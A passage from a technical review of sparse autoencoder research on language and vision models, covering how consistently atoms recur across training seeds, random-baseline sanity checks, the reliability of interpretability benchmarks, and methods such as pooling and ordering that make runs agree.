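Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart. Two atoms from different runs could each match the same atom in a third run at 0.7 and be perpendicular to each other. Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched atoms from two runs and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and below 2 for the lowest group. Each average comes from 20 pairs, so these ratings only roughly support a threshold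 near 0.7.

Atoms that point the same way can also have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test removed an atom's contribution from a layer, separately removed that of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. The pass rate was 12, 41 or 70 per cent, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None of the 3,200 matches with atoms that had stayed random during training passed.

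Li also derived the corresponding error at the layer itself:

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ is the cosine between their lists of coefficients over all tokens, and r is the ratio of the lengths of those lists. If c = 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51, even if both atoms are active on exactly the same tokens. That is twice the limit of 0.25. To get below the limit, c must be at least 0.87. This error correctly predicted the result of the output test for about 99 per cent of pairs, so a pair that barely reaches 0.7 will rarely have the same effect on the network.

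### How many atoms recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens in the same order. By their strict definition, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their atoms. In the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 atoms each shared only 30 per cent. The cosine similarities between matched atoms formed a high group and a low group, so most atoms were matched with either a close counterpart or an almost unrelated atom.

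Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the atoms in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every atom had the same 58 per cent chance of being missing from each new run, only about 1 per cent (0.58 to the power 8) would have been missing from all eight. So some atoms are much more likely to recur than others. The share found in only one run also fell by less with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

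Many atoms without a counterpart in the other run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted 86.5 per cent of test cases correctly. The atom matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss patterns that people would recognise, and a good description of an atom doesn't show that it will appear in another run.

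Settings strongly affected how much the dictionaries from different seeds overlapped. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active atoms per activation, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed better than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. These trends count against feature absorption as the main cause of disagreement, because absorption increases with fewer active atoms and longer training, while disagreement decreases.

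Runs with very small dictionaries can agree almost completely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a dictionary of 15 atoms five times, and on average 93.3 per cent of the atoms matched. Enlarging a dictionary can increase or reduce agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms lowered the share of atoms that almost never recur from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

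### Why reported figures differ so widely

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion than Paulo and Belrose. They matched atoms with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the absolute cosines, a measure they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. The coefficient was 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M.

Two dictionaries can have a mean cosine of 0.80 between paired atoms even when far fewer than 80 per cent of the atoms recur. If a match requires a cosine above 0.7, every atom would match if all the pairs were at 0.80, but only a third would match if a third of the pairs were at 1 and the rest were just below 0.7. The mean would be 0.80 in both cases.

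In this case, however, the dictionaries also differed. About 83 per cent of Song and colleagues' matched pairs have cosines above 0.58, and these must average roughly 0.9 to produce the overall mean of 0.80. The other 17 per cent average about 0.35. Most of their atoms would probably count as matched even with a threshold of 0.7. The dictionaries had half as many atoms as those of Paulo and Belrose and came from a different part of the network. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve. Their measure ignores the reading vectors, which also makes high agreement easier to reach.

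The average cosine was also much lower for rare atoms than for common ones. It was 0.51 for atoms active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times per million. Frequency only partly explains which atoms recur, because Paulo and Belrose found many frequently active atoms that did not.

The two teams disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK scored higher than ReLU with an L1 penalty. Their ReLU dictionaries contained more rarely active atoms, which pulled down the average. This may account for some of the difference, but nobody seems to have compared the two results under the same settings.

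At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of atoms matched across seeds. It counted a pair as a match only if each atom was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This rule is strict, but it is unlikely to explain such a low figure by itself, because nearest neighbours and one-to-one matches often coincide elsewhere.

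The amount of training data can make a difference this large. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on part of the data with a reference trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. By the strict definition, a BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million activations shared 2 per cent of its atoms with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29 per cent. Reconstruction was close to the reference with far less data, so a researcher who monitors only reconstruction error may stop training before the atoms have stabilized.

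### Agreement that comes from a shared seed

Autoencoders trained from the same seed can look more alike than those trained from different seeds. Balagansky and colleagues matched atoms between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that the successful matching depended on this. If two autoencoders start with identical atoms, a rarely active atom may hardly change in either of them during training. The two copies would then match almost perfectly because of their shared starting point, rather than because of any structure in the network.

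A similar problem may affect the experiment with different amounts of data. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched atoms, and in two of them both atoms have the same index in their dictionaries (2782, for example). If the initial weights were independent, the chance of this would be at most about 1 in 16,000 for each pair, so the runs probably began with the same weights. One of the two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, but both of its descriptions mention mathematical expressions, so the match may reflect related content, the shared initial weights, or both. At 5 million activations, atoms and reading vectors gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the dictionary, but some of this agreement may also come from the shared initial weights.

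### What 96 runs show about individual atoms

Comparing two runs shows only whether an atom in one has a match in the other. To estimate how often each atom recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 atoms, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion activations. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The atom's reappearance rate is that count divided by 95, so an atom with matches in 76 runs has a rate of 0.8.

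The rates averaged about 0.75, with a peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. The researchers call an atom stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Two of their tables cover this setting and differ slightly, with 45 or 52 per cent of atoms stable and 8 or 10 per cent unstable. Many atoms fall between the two cut-offs, so the dictionary doesn't split cleanly into two groups.

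The share of unstable atoms fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent as training grew to 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more than the length of training, as the next table shows for the same layer and dictionary size.

| Type | Active atoms | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
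| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable autoencoder was also the least accurate, but greater stability didn't always come with lower accuracy. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with 80 active atoms and had a third as many unstable atoms. TopK autoencoders with fewer active atoms (a smaller k) were more stable. But if k is too small, the wrong atoms can be optimal, and many runs could then agree on them.

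Stable atoms were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. The two kinds also responded to different things. When a language model described the atoms from examples, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable atoms and 11 per cent of those of stable atoms. For "phrase", the figures were 4 and 32 per cent. A typical unstable atom responded to words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one to reflexive pronouns. Given labelled examples of the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new ones as stable or unstable.

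The stable atoms also accounted for most of what the dictionary contributed. Gerasimov and colleagues set the coefficients of randomly chosen atoms to zero and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing stable atoms did much more damage, even though they removed four unstable atoms for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. An unstable atom can therefore have a clear description but matter little to the output, at least when removed as part of a random group.

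Lim and colleagues tested whether one run is enough to predict which atoms will recur. They trained three autoencoders, each with 8,192 atoms, on Pythia-70m and computed six statistics for each atom from a single run. One was crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded atoms recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to arrange the atoms differently. Crowding alone ranked a random stable atom above a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for frequency alone and 87 per cent for all six statistics together. Fitting such a predictor still requires several runs, although one fitted on Pythia-70m also worked well on larger Pythia models.

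### Different axes for the same space

An atom found in only one run may still belong to a structure found in both. Suppose that some activations form a round cloud in a plane, with both coordinates drawn independently from the same bell curve. The point (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1 on the original axes. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, its coordinates are 2.83 and −1.41, and they reconstruct the point equally well. Because rotation doesn't change the cloud's shape, the average error and the average size of the coefficients are also the same for every rotation. Two runs could therefore learn different axes for the same plane.

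Rotating two perpendicular axes within their plane wouldn't produce many failed matches, because each old axis always has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of the new ones, ignoring signs. Matches get worse as the number of dimensions grows. If 1,600 atoms, about a tenth of the dictionary, pointed in random directions within a 450-dimensional subspace, an atom's best match in another run would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. Comparing the two runs' subspaces would still show complete agreement.

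Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that the unstable atoms from different GPT-2 runs lie largely in the same subspace. In an activation space of 768 dimensions, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable atoms. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms captured those of other runs almost as well as its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms by their direction in one run worked about equally well in another.

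The evidence is weaker than the phrase "reproducible subspace" may suggest, because the subspace is so large. A fixed subspace of 450 dimensions captures, on average, 59 per cent of the squared length of a random direction in this space, so two runs would overlap considerably by chance. It is more telling that the overlap between runs was almost as large as the overlap within one run.

Earlier work had also found more agreement between spaces than between atoms. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two dictionaries trained with different seeds on a one-layer language model. No atoms matched exactly, but after pairs that didn't represent concepts were removed, one measure of the similarity between the spaces reached 0.94 out of 1.

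Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace can cause instability. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and 20 more lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly. Atoms for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, but the runs agreed on much of the space these atoms occupied.

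Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. If each run's 20 atoms pointed in random directions in the plane, nearly every atom would have a partner within 45 degrees in another run and would count as recurring. So either the learned atoms pointed partly out of the plane, or only a few of them represented it. The researchers present the subspace account as one possible mechanism and don't claim it explains every unstable atom.

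Lim and colleagues raise a related objection. If a crowded subspace recurs, another run might contain an atom within 46 degrees of the original by luck, and the original would be wrongly counted as stable. They checked whether matched atoms were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their coefficients was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Stable atoms therefore seem to recur as individual atoms. This doesn't contradict the subspace account of unstable atoms, which by definition have almost no matches to check.

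### Pooling atoms from several runs

If some atoms recur in nearly every run, a researcher can build a dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several runs and went through them one by one, dropping any atom whose cosine similarity with an already kept atom was 0.7 or more. They then estimated how often each remaining atom reappeared across runs and used the 16,384 atoms with the highest rates to initialize a new autoencoder, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

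The pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, contained far fewer unstable atoms, and needed only a modest number of source runs. A dictionary built from the atoms with the lowest rates did worse than an autoencoder with random initial weights and the same brief training. On standard tests, the pooled dictionary was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single atom (0.673 against 0.656) and had clearer descriptions (0.850 against 0.818), but it was slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090 against 0.107).

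Pooling produced a more stable dictionary with hardly any loss of accuracy, which switching autoencoder types had mostly failed to do. But it requires several full training runs, and because it selects atoms that recur, their stability isn't independent evidence that the network uses them. The brief training also made some atoms less likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction and aren't simply noise.

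## What random baselines reveal about trained dictionaries

An atom that recurs in every run may still be no more useful than a random direction. Researchers usually judge dictionaries by scores, such as explained variance or how well short descriptions fit the atoms. A score of 0.87 out of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random dictionary would score. Researchers can get this random baseline by repeating the procedure with random values in place of one part. In the study of BERT, readers found themes in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons.

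Researchers can randomise the atoms, the inputs on which each atom is active, or the network itself. If the random version scores nearly as well as the trained one, which conclusion they can't draw depends on what they randomised.

| Random part | What training can still adjust | Conclusion that a high baseline score blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | The encoder | The score shows that the atoms are directions the network uses |
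| Activation patterns | The atoms and the activation thresholds | The score shows that training found the right inputs for each atom |
| Network | The whole dictionary | The score shows that the dictionary describes something the network learned |

A random baseline can only weaken the evidence for a trained dictionary. If random atoms score as well as trained ones, the score is not evidence that the trained atoms are the network's own directions, but it doesn't rule that out either.

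### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data so that they could compare the learned atoms with the true features. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, with coefficients near 1. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one data point in 16 to about one in 300,000. The autoencoders had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active atoms per data point, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if at least one atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

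When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When frequencies were unequal, BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9 per cent) and JumpReLU 225 (7 per cent), and both explained 71 per cent of the variance. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly, while TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features.

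TopK recovered nearly all the features, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK recovered almost none, although the two methods differ only in how the encoder selects atoms, with TopK applying the limit of 20 to each data point separately. The failures therefore come from how particular autoencoders train.

Explaining 67 per cent of the variance is not a strong reconstruction here, because the data contain no noise and the true directions with the right coefficients would explain all of it. The experiment shows that a dictionary can explain two thirds of the variance when almost all of its atoms are wrong, but not that it could explain 99 per cent that way.

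The 9 per cent figure also counts every feature equally, however rare. Korznikov and colleagues found that the autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features. The most common 9 per cent account for about 60 per cent of all the times a feature is active, which is why explained variance can be fairly high when most features are missing. If TopK's 43 per cent were also the most common features, they would account for nearly 99 per cent of those times.

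The artificial data are more crowded than the language-model dictionaries in the same study. For random dictionaries, restricted isometry depends on how the dimension compares with k log(K/k), where k is the number of active atoms and K the total. That quantity is about 102 for the artificial data, slightly more than their 100 dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 atoms active in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 980, less than half the dimension. Recovery could therefore be easier in a language model, although real features are correlated and these artificial ones are not. On SynthSAEBench, where the artificial features are correlated, TopK again came closest to the true features. With 20 active atoms, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest atom was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three.

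### Frozen dictionaries on language models

On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, 500 million tokens of text, and dictionaries with 32 times as many atoms as dimensions. The three baselines restrict training in different ways:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms keep their random starting directions, and the encoder learns.
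- Soft-frozen decoder: each atom can turn, but its cosine with its starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
- Frozen encoder: the reading vectors keep their random starting values, while the atoms and the activation thresholds learn.

Four scores measured the results: explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model describes an atom, then uses the description to sort 100 texts by whether they activate it. Probing picks the one or five atoms most closely related to a labelled concept and trains a classifier on their coefficients. Guessing would score 0.5 on both interpretability and probing. Causal editing tests whether changing some coefficients can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Its score averages the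 success rates for changing the target fact and for leaving the others alone.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active atoms on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
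| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained atoms averaged 0.90 for interpretability and the soft-frozen ones about 0.87. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its atoms scoring above 0.7. The advantage TopK had on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions also came close to the fully trained one.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all three measures. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 in editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 in probing.

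The editing score also has a high floor of about 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would always fail on the target fact and always succeed on the others. One of the frozen decoders on Llama 3 8B collapsed in training, explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing in probing, yet it scored 0.485 in editing. The fully trained autoencoder of the same type scored only 0.527, so on this model the editing score hardly separates a working dictionary from a broken one. The comparison is more useful at the middle layer of Gemma, where the trained dictionary scored 0.22 above the floor and the frozen decoder 0.05 above it.

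Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each score, with three seeds per version. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, in 21 for one-atom probing and in 20 for editing. A test with only three seeds per version can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining tests don't show that the versions are equally good.

### What the free parts can learn

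An autoencoder with a frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can still adjust every weight in its encoder. The encoder has 73,728 reading vectors with 2,304 entries each, or about 170 million weights. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when each atom is active, which the encoder alone determines.

Chanin (2026) confirmed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* with a published 16,384-atom dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. In one test he shuffled the atoms so that each coefficient multiplied the wrong atom. In another he replaced all the weights with random values and set the threshold to keep the usual number of atoms active.

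| Version | Probing, five atoms | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Atoms shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to the probing or interpretability scores, so neither score is evidence that the atoms point in the right directions. The frozen decoder's good probing result shows that an encoder can learn useful activation patterns even when the atoms are random, but we can't infer anything about trained atoms from it.

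The untrained dictionary in the last row, which has random weights, scored about two thirds of the way from guessing to the trained score on probing. This is partly because the probing test uses labelled examples to pick the best five of 16,384 atoms, and among so many, some will be related to the concept by chance. The editing test also uses examples to learn which coefficients to change.

Reconstruction needs surprisingly little learning too. Take any vector in 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 random atoms. The cosines between the atoms and the vector are typically about 0.02 in size, but the 160 highest average 0.066. Adding up those 160 atoms gives a component of 160 × 0.066 ≈ 10.5 along the vector. Their other components point in unrelated directions and add up to a length of only about √160 ≈ 12.6. The cosine between the sum and the vector is then

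10.5 / √(10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.64,

so a suitable multiple of the sum explains 0.64², or 41 per cent, of the vector's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen atoms evenly from all directions, the autoencoder explained 43 per cent of the variance. Activations aren't spread evenly, so the close match is partly luck, but choosing well from a long random list is clearly enough for a reconstruction of roughly this quality. The 57 per cent in the earlier table comes from atoms drawn with the same covariance as real activations, which already contain some information about the network.

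Freezing a random encoder limits what training can change. A random reading vector with a high threshold activates its atom only for activations far along a random direction. Similar texts often lie close together there, as they did in BERT, so training can still turn the atom towards whatever those activations have in common.

### Lazy training

The soft-frozen decoder is harder to dismiss than the fully frozen one, because it did as well as full training in editing, a test that does depend on the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues designed it to test a hypothesis about lazy training, a term from neural network theory for training in which the weights stay close to their random starting values but the loss still falls a long way, because many small changes add up.

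They noticed signs of this in a JumpReLU autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. After 5 per cent of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most atoms still pointed almost where they had started. After 10 per cent, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosines between the atoms and their starting directions were still around 0.8. At a cosine of 0.8, 64 per cent of an atom's squared length lies along its random starting direction. If atoms stayed that close to their starting directions until the end of training, the recovered directions would mostly reflect their initialisation.

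Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen atoms can't represent the network's features. The probability that a given direction lies within a cosine of 0.8 of even one of 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so no atom can turn far enough to point along it. But an atom doesn't have to point along a feature to carry information about it. Let s be the atom's starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it. The atom

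0.8s + 0.6f

obeys the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The best of 73,728 random atoms would typically reach only about 0.09. Several soft-frozen atoms can do better together, because their random parts partly cancel. The sum of ten atoms that share f but have unrelated starting directions has a cosine of 0.92 with f.

When each atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 18 degrees, the soft-frozen autoencoder explained 69 per cent of the variance and scored 0.68 in editing. With the same kind of random start and no turning, the figures were 43 per cent and 0.56. These small turns therefore closed about 60 per cent of the gap to full training in explained variance and about three quarters of the gap in editing. Probing, which doesn't depend directly on the atoms, showed no such gain.

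The soft-frozen result indicates that a dictionary can edit facts as well as a fully trained one even when all its atoms are far from the network's exact directions. A good editing score therefore isn't evidence that individual atoms are accurate. The result doesn't show that learning the atoms is unnecessary, because although the baseline is described as "random", training still changes its atoms a great deal.

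It also doesn't show that ordinary training stays lazy, because the published measurements of how far atoms move cover only the first 10 per cent of training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that atoms can keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when atoms from different runs agreed no better than random dictionaries would. Agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average best cosine between runs reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the random value. In three Pythia models, reconstruction also improved early and agreement late.

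Atoms that stay close to independent random starts can't easily match closely across seeds. If two runs each turn an atom towards f as far as the soft-frozen constraint allows, they produce 0.8s₁ + 0.6f and 0.8s₂ + 0.6f. When the starting directions s₁ and s₂ are unrelated, the cosine between these atoms is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Many atoms in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries matched across seeds at 0.7 or more, so they must have moved well away from their starting directions. Lazy training is still a plausible description of atoms that rarely activate and so get few updates, and of dictionaries whose training ended as soon as reconstruction levelled off.

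### Dictionaries for untrained networks

The remaining control trains the dictionary normally, but on an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this control to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It trains TopK autoencoders, with 32 active atoms and 64 times as many atoms as dimensions, on five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

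| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Randomised with embeddings | Random | Random |
| Randomised without embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

Both randomised versions used random values with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. A language model described 100 atoms from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the atom.

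In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The untrained networks' explained variance and other reconstruction measures were also mostly closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the smallest models, untrained networks scored lower relative to trained ones. This fits an earlier Anthropic result, in which interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In a subset of the models, training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference.

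Fully random networks scored well, while the control scored poorly despite its trained weights. High scores therefore depend on each token entering the network as the same vector every time. At layer 20 of a randomised Pythia-6.9b, for example, one atom was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a company. Such an atom is easy to describe, even though it reflects only the token.

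Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activation spread across different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. Only the trained networks had atoms that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the structure in random networks. The first is that text already consists of sparse combinations of features, and random layers preserve them. If an input is c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives c₁Wv₁ + c₂Wv₂, which has different directions but the same sparse coefficients. The second is that random layers make their inputs sparser. In a test on artificial data, autoencoders needed much less activity to rebuild sparse combinations than to rebuild Gaussian noise. After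 both passed through a small random network, the difference nearly disappeared, so the network's outputs were fairly sparse for either input. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more.

Neither explanation implies that the dictionaries were wrong. A random network does carry the identity of each token forward, and an atom for "Stark" describes this correctly. But the experiment rules out using a high average interpretability score as evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to how language models wrote and tested the descriptions.

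### How well the scores separate dictionaries

If scores can't distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, they may also be too coarse for comparing trained dictionaries with each other. Chanin checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, which includes the probing and editing tests above. He ran each test five times on the same dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random choices within the test. From the variation in scores, he calculated how large the difference between two dictionaries' scores must be to be reliable when each is tested once.

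He then trained four deliberately different autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them repeatedly during training. The last column of the table gives the variation between these autoencoders divided by the fluctuation in a single autoencoder's score from one checkpoint to the next. A value of 1 means the differences are no larger than the fluctuations.

| Score | Average on one dictionary | Smallest reliable difference | Differences relative to fluctuations |
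|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five atoms | 0.800 | 0.008 | 5 to 7 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one atom | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 |

For explained variance, the value in the last column was 14.2. Interpretability scores are stable when researchers repeat the test on one dictionary, but they are poor for distinguishing between dictionaries. In one-atom probing, the gap between the trained and frozen decoders is 0.029, which is smaller than the 0.035 needed to detect a difference with a single pair of tests. This comparison is only rough, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds and used a different dictionary.

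Similar autoencoders were much harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven were basic measures linked to reconstruction. Most of the other scores depended more on the seed and the choice of checkpoint than on the variant. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily pick a winner that would not come out ahead with another seed.

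Two tests of removing specific information did even worse. At many settings, their scores fell during training, which would mean that dictionaries get worse as they learn. On artificial data, one of the tests gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Probing accuracy did track how well dictionaries recovered the true features, but it approached its maximum too early. With 16 atoms, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, while the average cosine between atoms and their matched true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

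### Poor dictionaries or weak scores

If a random baseline scores as well as a trained dictionary, the dictionary could be poor or the metric could be weak. Korznikov and colleagues shifted their emphasis from the first explanation to the second when they revised *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the February abstract, they concluded that autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised abstract, which appears in the ICML listing, they concluded instead that current metrics "are insufficient to certify" that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. Both abstracts give the same headline scores for language models, but the revised one reports poor recovery on artificial data for three of four types of autoencoder, rather than for autoencoders in general.

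The baselines support only the later conclusion. If shuffling the atoms doesn't change a score, that score can't show whether the atoms are good or bad. The case against the dictionaries needs other evidence, such as the artificial data, feature absorption and the atoms that don't recur across seeds. The baselines also provide some evidence in the dictionaries' favour, because the fully trained dictionaries explained more variance in every comparison.

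Korznikov and colleagues now recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and measuring the gap between it and them on each score separately, rather than giving a single pass or fail. The most useful scores are those on which random atoms do badly. Editing on the middle layer of Gemma is one of the few such scores so far, and even there the soft-frozen atoms did as well as the trained ones.

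## Making runs agree, and what agreement shows

Dictionaries can score well even when their atoms are mostly random, so many researchers prefer to test whether separate training runs find the same atoms. Researchers can change training to make such agreement more likely. Pooling atoms from finished runs helps but requires several full runs. Other methods narrow the choice of dictionaries within a single run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does this by penalising large weights. The four methods below order the atoms, tie them to the data, keep them apart, or compute their coefficients more carefully.

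### Putting the atoms in order

The atoms in an ordinary dictionary have no set order. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) imposes one by training an autoencoder to rebuild each activation from the first atom alone, from the first two, from the first three, and so on, minimizing a weighted average of the errors. Matryoshka autoencoders do the same for only a handful of list lengths, so the atoms added between one length and the next remain interchangeable.

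Suppose activations form an oval cloud in a plane, with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. If both atoms can be active, any two that aren't parallel can reconstruct every point, so different runs could return different pairs. The first atom alone leaves an average squared error of 1 if it lies along the long axis, 2.5 at 45 degrees to it, and 4 along the short axis. The long axis is therefore the single best direction for the first atom under the ordered score. In a round cloud, every direction would leave the same error, so ordering wouldn't help.

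Wang and colleagues present a theorem that, under a condition on the spark, the best ordered dictionary contains the true atoms sorted by how often they are active. This ordering can't hold in general, because the score also depends on the size of the coefficients. For example, if one feature is active on 40 per cent of inputs with coefficient 1, and a second, perpendicular feature is active on another 20 per cent with coefficient 2, putting the more common feature first leaves an error of 0.8, while putting the rarer one first leaves 0.4. The best dictionary therefore puts the rarer feature first.

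In a test with 100 artificial features in 80 dimensions, ordering raised the average cosine between learned and true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81. The average cosine between runs rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. In a second test, modelled on the artificial data of Song and colleagues, ordered autoencoders were about as consistent as TopK and Matryoshka ones.

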